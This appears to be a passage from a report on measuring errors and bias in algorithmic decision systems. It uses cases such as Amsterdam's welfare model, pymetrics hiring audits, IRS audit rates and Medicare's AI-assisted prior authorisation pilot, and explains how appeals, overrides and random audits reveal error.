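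The shares of cases worth investigating are far above the roughly 7% that caseworkers flagged, which suggests that the sample contained many more problem cases than the normal flow of applications. The figures are useful for showing how the measures disagree, but they are a poor guide to the error rates the city would have had in ordinary use.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's 2017 equation, which links the error rates within a group, can be rearranged as:

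FPR ÷ (1 − FNR) = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the miss rate, FDR the false discovery rate and p the share of the group that the software should flag. If the software raises some false flags and two groups have the same false discovery rate but different values of p, the right-hand side of the equation differs between them, so their false positive rates or miss rates must differ too.

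Based on Amsterdam's figures, if a third of the flags in each group had been wrong, the share of sound applications wrongly flagged would have been 0.44 times the share of problem applications caught among Dutch applicants, and 0.74 times among non-Dutch applicants. If the model had caught half the problem applications in each group, it would have wrongly flagged 22% of sound Dutch applications and 37% of sound non-Dutch ones.

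Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their theorem concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold for a flag. They considered three conditions:

- A given score means the same risk in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 should be flagged, whichever group they belong to.
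- People who should be flagged have the same average score in each group.
- People who should not be flagged have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same p or the software predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

Neither theorem rules out equality between groups on the measure Amsterdam chose, the false positive share. This equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so all three can be equal between groups whatever the value of p. The remaining differences would then appear in the miss rate and the false positive rate.

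The theorems don't prove Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, and the Amsterdam figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had ignored a random third of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in points | Original model | After ignoring a third of the non-Dutch flags |
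|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Miss rate | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same, although two of them now run in the opposite direction. The policy would be a bad one because it openly treats people differently by nationality and misses more mistakes. A better way to get a similar result would be to use a more accurate model. If a model caught 80% of problem applications in each group and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, every gap in the table would narrow, including the gap in false discovery rate, which would be 4.6 points.

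Trade-offs are still common when developers can't improve the model and can only move its thresholds. If Amsterdam had flagged only the riskiest non-Dutch applicants, it would have wrongly flagged fewer of them. But the remaining flags would probably have been more reliable, widening the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had a similar effect in practice. It reduced the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially increased the gap in false discovery rates. It also increased the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. An organisation should therefore recalculate all the measures for every group after each correction.

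### How many people a comparison needs

The sample-size formula for trials also works for comparing groups. An organisation needs 7.85 × (0.137 × 0.863 + 0.177 × 0.823) ÷ 0.04², or about 1,290 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of telling a false positive share of 13.7% from one of 17.7%. It needs about 4,900 in each group if the gap is half that size, 13.7% against 15.7%.

The number also depends on the measure, because each one has a different denominator.

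| Measure | Rates | Needed in each group | Applicants who would supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% and 17.7% | 1,290 applicants | 1,290 Dutch, 1,290 non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% and 33.3% | 910 flagged applicants | 2,600 Dutch, 1,700 non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% and 43.9% | 106 applicants with sound forms | 200 Dutch, 260 non-Dutch |

Comparing false positive rates requires the fewest applicants because the gap between the groups is so wide. But to calculate these rates, someone has to investigate unflagged applications too, which raises the cost per applicant.

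A comparison can miss a large gap in error rates when one group is small, even if the other is very large. If the smaller group has 200 people and the other has a million, the gap in false positive share has to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the pilot could establish

Amsterdam's pilot, with nearly 1,600 applications, was too small to reliably detect a gap of 4 percentage points between two groups. Even if the groups had been equal, with 800 people each, the city would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

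The reported 22% difference between women and men is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If the groups were equal in size and the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of men and 16.7% of women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.5 to +6.5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. If the model instead wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the interval would run from 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

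The reversal is also hard to attribute to the reweighting, because the applicants had changed as well. The first test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the pilot used those from mid-2023. Running both versions of the model on the same applications separates the two effects. Lighthouse Reports was able to get results for both versions on both sets because the city ran the journalists' code on its own records and returned only totals, which avoided sharing personal data. But the comparison can't be complete, because the city had no routine reason to investigate pilot applications that the original model would have flagged and the reweighted one did not.

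The city also could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the pilot applications. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while Pulitzer Center says that a human also reviewed each application. The procedure described in the Algorithm Register may explain why these accounts differ. An investigator first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, while benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer them for investigation. People were therefore involved throughout, but they worked on cases the model had already sorted. The city could have kept a fair comparison by leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers who did not know whether the model had flagged them.

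The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, requires only verdicts on flagged applications and a count of everyone in the group, so applications that nobody investigated were less of a problem. But without checking a sample of unflagged applications, the city could not reliably calculate the model's false positive rate or how often it missed mistakes.

Investigators may also have found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants. If so, fewer flags on those applicants would count as false, and the model would seem to treat Dutch applicants worse. The same tendency could help explain why caseworkers had appeared biased against Dutch people in the earlier measurements. The city could have tested for it by asking experts to judge a sample of the investigated files with names and nationalities removed.

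The evidence that Smart Check failed at its main task is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was biased. It was meant to reduce investigations but increased them. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flags, but not the reversed bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added about 6,400 applications, enough to detect a gap of 2.5 points between two equal groups. It would also have put more people through needless investigations, which the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, felt he could not justify after seeing the first results.

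### Many groups and combinations of traits

Lighthouse Reports compared results for eight traits, including gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. If an organisation runs eight independent tests at the 5% level on an unbiased system, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 tests, the chance is 64%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the differences that an organisation reports. The organisation ranks its tests from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one arising by chance). It compares the first p-value with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and reports that difference and all those earlier in the ranking.

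| Comparison | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Sex | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Parenthood | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Age | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Disability | 0.300 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the organisation would report the first three gaps. The age gap would have counted as significant in a single test, but it doesn't here. That doesn't prove the system treats all ages alike, so age is worth testing again on the next batch of cases.

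Comparing one trait at a time can also miss a bias against a combination of traits. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 20% of women without a migration background, but 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the false positive share is 15% for men, women, migrants and people without a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off.

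Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical. Five traits with two values each make 32 groups, so the pilot's 1,600 applications would average only 50 per group. An organisation can instead choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or on how the model works, and collect enough cases for those.

### How pooled audits hid bias in hiring

Hiring audits usually compare selection rates, because employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule". A group may be suffering adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. The usual test statistic is:

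z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and s is the selection rate of both groups together. The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, applied this rule to about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics. Its models compared each applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff and recommended some of the applicants. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

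Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. Earlier research by pymetrics staff also reached this conclusion from pooled figures. But US guidance applies the rule to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues did this, some jobs failed.

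| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with at least 30 applicants from the group | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction for many tests | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions, after correction | 25.9% | 14.7% |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, illustrates how pooled rates can hide differences between jobs. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. If it recommended 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% and 50% for finance jobs, the pooled rates could both be 50%. The higher warehouse rate would not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

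The study probably understates the problem, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups it examined. The test also has little power for positions with few applicants. Suppose 300 white and 30 Black people apply for a job, and the model recommends 175 of the white applicants. The ratio of Black to white recommendation rates falls below 0.8 if the model recommends 13 or fewer of the Black applicants, but the difference is statistically significant only if it recommends 11 or fewer.

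These differences in selection don't show how many rejections were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not calculate a false positive rate or say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

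The study also found a harm that comparisons between groups don't measure. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Someone in a favoured group can still get no recommendations because the same vendor screens for many employers.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors analyse each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to merge data from several employers. An auditor who follows it could miss the kind of bias this study found.

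### When nobody records group membership

Organisations often can't compare error rates between groups because they have no record of who belongs to which group. Leaving ethnicity out of a model's inputs makes this problem worse if they also leave it out of the evaluation.

One method looks for unusual results without using group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied it to a simple set of rules that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used until 2023 to choose students for checks. Software sorts people into clusters by the characteristics the agency records, then looks for clusters that the rules select unusually often. Experts then have to work out who is in those clusters. In the invented benefits agency, the software might find a cluster of people with irregular income and several recent addresses, and caseworkers might recognise many of them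 as seasonal migrant workers. The method suggests where to look, but it can't measure the gap between ethnic groups, and it will miss a group that is spread evenly across the clusters.

Researchers can also estimate group membership when it is not recorded. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues studied audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black, then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

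The first method counts a person with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to make the gap look too small. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compares its values at 0% and 100%. This tends to make the gap look too large if the IRS audits people in mostly Black neighbourhoods more often, regardless of their own race. Under conditions that the researchers tested, the true gap lies between the two estimates. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

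### Random audits as an unbiased comparison

A higher audit rate for one group doesn't show whether the extra audits were justified. If an agency investigates only the people its software flags, it can't tell whether a group is flagged more often because it makes more mistakes. Random audits solve this problem because the software doesn't affect who is selected. They show how common mistakes are in each group, how many the software misses and how often it flags people who have done nothing wrong.

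Random audits also let researchers test selection rules that nobody has used. Once an agency has thoroughly checked a random sample, it can calculate which people in the sample another rule would have picked and what investigators would have found. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used those results to study why the racial gap in audit rates arose.

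Much of the difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. A rule that chose the claimants who underpaid the most tax would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. But rules that avoided audits with no result, or that looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to select more Black taxpayers. Audits with no result are roughly what this report calls false discoveries. An agency that tries only to make its flags reliable can therefore concentrate on errors that are easy to prove and miss larger sums owed by other people.

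Random audits mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented agency, 90% of employees' applications and 60% of self-employed people's are in order. Checking all 2,000 files in a month would give false positive rates of 10% for employees and 13.3% for self-employed people, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about zero to 6.7 points. If the agency checked a random tenth of applications each month, it would need ten months to reach the same precision. It should therefore keep random checks as light as accuracy allows and pay applicants while the checks are under way. It can also stratify the sample to include more people from small groups.

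### The UK's test on Universal Credit reviews

IBTimes UK reported on 19 November 2026 that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is accurate. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the selection could disadvantage some claimants.

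On 9 October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and what both rates were by protected characteristic, such as sex or race. In its reply of 22 October, published by UK Parliament, the department said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates. It listed the extension of Targeted Case Reviews among its measures against fraud and error but did not mention a model. The denial is compatible with the test because a review of whether a claim is accurate is not formally a fraud investigation, though the distinction may not matter to a claimant chosen for a needless review.

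Spencer's question would be worth asking about the new model, because the two rates together give each group's false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose.

The size of a gap matters as well as its statistical significance. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that it says show "consistent, statistically significant bias" in the department's older model, which scores almost a million requests for advance payments a year to pick out risky ones. With two groups of 500,000 and error rates of around 14%, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, so the phrase alone doesn't show how large the bias is.

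There are far fewer confirmed cases. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that staff had refused, over three years, about 7,000 requests identified by the advances model. A group that accounted for 1% of those refusals would have only about 70, too few for a precise comparison.

According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the letter, the department also reviews some low-risk requests as a control, but it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. Its estimate of this fraud for 2024/25 therefore ranges from nothing to £60 million. In the new test, it could avoid that uncertainty by sending reviewers a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects, without telling them which are which.

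## Appeals, overrides and complaints as evidence of error

An organisation that has never run a trial or checked a random sample still receives some evidence of error when applicants appeal, staff override recommendations, or people complain. This evidence takes little effort to collect and often arrives first, but it comes only from people who noticed a problem and acted on it.

| Signal | Who produces it | What it records | What it leaves out |
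|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The affected person, or someone acting for them | A challenge to a decision, and the verdict on it | Wrong decisions that nobody challenged, including those in the person's favour |
| Override | Staff who use the system | A disagreement with a recommendation | Wrong recommendations that staff accepted |
| Complaint | Anyone who deals with the system | Trouble of any kind, such as a delay or a blank letter | People who had the same trouble and said nothing |
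| Incident report | The system's maker or user, writing to a regulator | A serious harm or a near miss | Harm that nobody noticed or connected with the system |

### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

Suppose an agency denies 1,000 requests, 10 people appeal and 8 of them win. If the appeal verdicts are correct, 8 denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nobody has checked the other 990, so the number of wrong denials could be anything from 8 to 998. An 80% success rate on appeal therefore does not mean that 80% of all denials were wrong.

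The error rate among all denials is:

error rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that people appeal, s is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. Appeal records supply a and s. To estimate u, experts have to judge a random sample of the unappealed denials. If they check 200 of the 990 and find 20 errors, u is about 10% and the total number of wrong denials is about 107, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 145.

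Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, shows how wide the range can be. Through Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover many members and often require approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. These insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The figures in the table cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. Those for skilled nursing facilities come from PALTmed (2026).

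| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Traditional Medicare, some hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% | 94.9% |
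| Traditional Medicare, some medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

In traditional Medicare, appeals about equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals about ambulances. But so few people appealed equipment denials that equipment had the lowest share of denials known to be wrong.

The share of appealed denials that are overturned is easy to confuse with the share of all denials that are overturned. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing, or about 17% of all skilled nursing denials. A June letter to Medicare's administrators from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) and other members of Congress says instead that 95% of denied requests for care after a hospital stay were overturned on appeal. Insurers reversed a much smaller share of appealed denials for two other kinds of such care, 36% for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation,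 according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, give or take about 4 percentage points, whereas more than 80% of appeals that year succeeded. Both figures can be right, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

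The insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior authorisation denials, according to Advisory Board (2022). The file review also identified causes, which a count of appeals can't do. HHS OIG (2022) explains that some insurers had applied clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules or asked for unnecessary documents, and others had made manual or system errors.

An appeal may succeed because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the original request, KFF notes, so a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. The success rate also depends on who hears the appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider their own denials first, and their reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). An insurer at the bottom of that range may make better first decisions, or it may be less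 willing to admit mistakes.

### What an override can mean

An override shows only that a person's decision differed from the software's. A caseworker at the invented benefits agency who clears a flag may have noticed that the software misread a payslip, may have phoned the employer and learned something that was not available to the software, or may trust some kinds of applicant more than others.

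To separate these cases, the agency needs to record the software's recommendation, the caseworker's decision, the reason for it and the evidence behind it. The caseworker should enter the reason when making the decision, before anyone knows the outcome, which the agency adds later. NAIRO, a trade body for organisations that review medical decisions, similarly wants reviewers' authority to override AI to be documented in each case.

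The outcome is the hardest part to obtain, because nobody normally investigates an application after a caseworker clears it. The agency therefore has to send a random sample of the cleared applications, say 60, to investigators without telling them about the flag or the override.

| Caseworker's reason for clearing the flag | Overrides checked | Application was in order |
|---|---|---|
| Software misread a document in the file | 20 | 19 |
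| Employer confirmed the income by telephone | 20 | 17 |
| Applicant seemed genuine | 20 | 8 |

About 36% of all the agency's flags are wrong, so a caseworker who cleared 20 flags at random would be right about 7 times. Caseworkers who give either of the first two reasons are right far more often than that, while those who write "Applicant seemed genuine" are right little more often than chance. The first reason points to a fault in how the software reads documents, and the second to information that the agency could collect for everyone.

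That reason may also hide a bias. Suppose 16 of those 20 applicants were employees and 4 were self-employed, although the software flags more than twice as many self-employed people as employees. Flags on employees are wrong more often, so clearing 16 flagged employees and 4 flagged self-employed people at random would have been right about 11 times. The caseworkers were right only 8 times, which suggests that they favoured employees without good reason. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, but they justify checking more.

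The agency should also check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted, because a low override rate is weak evidence that a system is accurate. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, followed most of the erroneous scores their software produced.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal faults that no appeal would, such as a decision letter that never arrived. Their number is hard to interpret, because a rise from 40 a month to 80 may reflect more errors, more cases or a story in the local newspaper. They are most useful as clues. If three people complain about blank letters, the agency can check every letter it sent that month and calculate what share were blank.

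Incident reports can contain more detail, since the organisation that writes one can consult its own logs. But someone first has to notice the harm, connect it with the system and be willing to report it. A regulator that doesn't know what share of serious incidents is reported can't estimate how many occurred. Three reports would represent about 60 incidents if organisations report one in twenty, but six if they report half.

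For the same reason, the lack of serious incident reports in the early months of Utah's prescription pilot is only mildly reassuring. A patient who gets worse on an unsuitable medicine may blame the illness and never report the renewal.

### AI-assisted prior authorisation in Medicare

Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, extended the requirement to more services in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including nerve stimulators, some steroid injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

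Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software and clinicians compare an advance request with Medicare's existing coverage rules, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if urgent. Before the company denies a request, a clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet the rules. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

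The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they deny a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several checks on this incentive. Companies receive nothing for a denial that a resubmission or appeal overturns, CMS audits their decisions, and poor accuracy or slow answers reduce their pay. But the first check works only if someone challenges the denial. At traditional Medicare's 2022 rates, successful appeals would cancel payment for fewer than 2% of denials, though resubmissions may cancel more.

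The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. The first batch, about 1,000 pages, shows that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. The records also show that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%.

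In October, EFF released over 800 more pages of records (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). They include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Doctors' complaints led CMS to write to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

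Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Another company, Zyter, said its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". CMS says that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay, but The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that this statement predates the October release. CMS had also told members of Congress that companies were answering within about one to three days. DelBene and her colleagues replied that this seemed to leave out the time doctors then wait for the tracking number they need to submit a claim.

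The records are strong evidence of delay and disorder but much weaker evidence of wrong denials. If CMS is right that doctors request some of these services needlessly, a company that denies half its requests could be correct in most of those denials. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of sound decisions. For example, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

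An audit limited to denials would also miss any requests dismissed by mistake, because nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical need. Innovaccer's later figures, in Innovaccer & Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), cover 45,000 cases since May. Innovaccer dismissed about 22%, for example because the service was not in the programme, and was awaiting medical records for about 15%. It says it approves about 80%, which can only refer to the cases it decides. On that reading, it had dismissed about 9,900 cases and denied about 5,700.

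In their letter, DelBene and her colleagues asked CMS for WISeR's appeal and reversal rates and the date it would publish its first audit. CMS does not appear to have published the rates. There is also no public count of how often clinicians reject denials the software suggests. Two of the companies referred questions about such data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. Independent experts could settle much of the dispute by reviewing 250 random denials from each company, enough to estimate each company's error rate to within about 4 to 6 percentage points.

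### Who does not appeal

People can't appeal a decision they haven't heard about. In late February, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors, and Innovaccer reports high volumes of returned mail. Some people hear about the decision but not how it was made. One patient discovered only at his third denial that AI had been involved, according to BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*.

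WISeR's rules require a denial letter to give detailed reasons and describe the options for challenging the decision. A doctor who is given no reasons does not know which document was missing or which rule the request failed, and so has little basis for a challenge.

Cost may be the largest obstacle to appeals in WISeR. Anyone can resubmit a request, but formal appeal rights begin only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, so somebody must risk an unpaid bill before appealing. Patients whose doctors won't take that risk may go without treatment, and they will never appear in the appeal figures.

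Obstacles like these can raise the success rate of appeals to a more alarming level while reducing the number of errors found. Suppose 200 of 1,000 denials are wrong. When the appeal form is short and there is no fee, 100 people with wrong denials and 100 with correct ones appeal, so half the appeals succeed. If the agency introduces a fee, perhaps only 40 people with wrong denials and 10 with correct ones appeal. The success rate rises to 80%, but 60 fewer people get what they were entitled to.

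Unequal obstacles to appealing can also hide a bias or create the appearance of one. If the agency wrongly denies 200 people in each of two groups, and 30% of those people appeal in the first group but only 10% in the second, it will see 60 successful appeals from the first group and 20 from the second. It can measure this gap by taking the wrong denials that experts find in a random sample and comparing the share appealed in each group. To test whether its denial letters contribute to the gap, it could send a plainer version to a random half of the people it turns down.

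A sample of denials, however well drawn, misses the people who never applied. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of WISeR's first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six WISeR states, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. Some of that fall is probably the reduction in waste that CMS wanted, but some patients may also have lost useful treatment because their doctors decided that a request was not worth the trouble. To find these patients, reviewers would have to sample people with the relevant conditions instead of denials.

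## Turning findings into changes to the system

Trials, reviews and appeals help people only if the organisation then changes whatever caused the errors. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring of medical AI was easier to act on when it was tied to a set procedure for making corrections. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 studies of clinical models from March 2020 to December 2021, and only 9% mentioned any plan or method for updating the model. Almost all of those models were still in research, so the figure is weak evidence about products on sale.

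Two revisions are unusually well documented. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, reworked its AI assistant after staff ignored much of the assistant's advice. The assistant later went through a randomised trial. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, rebuilt a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### From a confirmed error to a tested change

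Suppose reviewers at the invented benefits agency have checked 100 flagged applications and found 36 needless flags. They begin by grouping these 36 cases. In 15, the applicant had a month without income; in 10, the software had misread a payslip; in 6, a document arrived after the software had run; and 5 fit no pattern.

To find the cause of a pattern, the agency changes one thing in each file and runs the software again. If it enters the correct payslip figure and 9 of the 10 flags disappear, the misreading caused those 9. If it fills the empty month with ordinary earnings and 13 of the 15 flags disappear, the software is reacting to the gap. To learn why, experts could rejudge 100 old training files that have a gap and are labelled "mistake". If 30 of them turn out to be in order, the software learned from wrong labels to flag gaps, and a new threshold would only hide the problem.

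After choosing a remedy, the agency runs the old and new versions on the same files, including files that the old version got right. Suppose that on 1,000 expertly checked files the new version corrects 40 errors and introduces 15. The files on which both versions give the same answer reveal nothing about the difference, so the test uses only the other 55:

z = (corrected − introduced) ÷ √(corrected + introduced)

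Here z is 25 ÷ √55, or 3.4, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But someone should still review the 15 new errors. If 12 of them involve self-employed people whom the software now flags for some other reason, the agency has mostly replaced one fault with another.

Testing the new version on old files is not enough, because the agency designed the remedy around them. The agency therefore runs the new version on fresh applications without letting it affect decisions, then releases it to a small share of cases, as HMRC did when it capped new Child Benefit enquiries at 50 a week. Before each stage, the agency writes down which result would make it return to the old version. Each stage also needs enough cases to reveal new faults. Someone who checks 300 cases has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of cases.

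Finally, the agency counts the original error again, using the same method. A fall doesn't prove that the remedy worked, because if the agency acted after an unusually bad month, the next month would probably have been better anyway. To find out, the agency can keep a random tenth of applications on the old version for a few weeks and compare the two groups, unless the fault is so serious that nobody should remain exposed to it.

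### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score ranks cases well, but the cut-off suits another place | New threshold | To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one US health system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37 |
| The model learned from wrong answers | Corrected labels | Epic replaced its definition of sepsis |
| The training data differ from live cases | Reweighted or added data | The Toronto kidney team retrained its model on old and new scans together |
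| The advice is irrelevant, or arrives at the wrong moment | Changed prompt or interface | Penda stopped its assistant asking for tests that its clinics don't offer |
| The system is unreliable for one kind of case | Narrower range of cases | Epic advises against using early sepsis scores for patients who have no blood count yet |
| Staff ignore good advice or use the tool too late | Retraining of staff | Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit |
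| The benefit no longer justifies the harm or cost | Withdrawal | Amsterdam shelved its welfare model after a disappointing pilot |

Even a fault in the score itself may need only a small repair. Otokiti and colleagues list methods that run from adjusting for a new base rate to refitting the entire model. The simplest one multiplies every person's odds by the same number:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

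Suppose the agency trained its software when 10% of applications contained a mistake, and 20% do now. The overall odds of a mistake have risen from 0.11 to 0.25, so every application's odds should be 2.25 times as high. An application that scored 30% should now score 49%. The order of the applications stays the same.

This repair works only if each warning sign means what it did before. Otokiti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat an order for a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, as a sign of the condition. If the hospital starts testing many more patients, the order becomes a weaker sign, and the developers have to re-estimate how much weight to give it.

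### How early use changed Penda's assistant

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda went through these steps. In the assistant it launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get comments from a language model. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and rated 85 of the comments good or outstanding and 14 neutral. One case had too few notes to judge. None of the comments was unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice, so Penda changed how and when the advice appeared.

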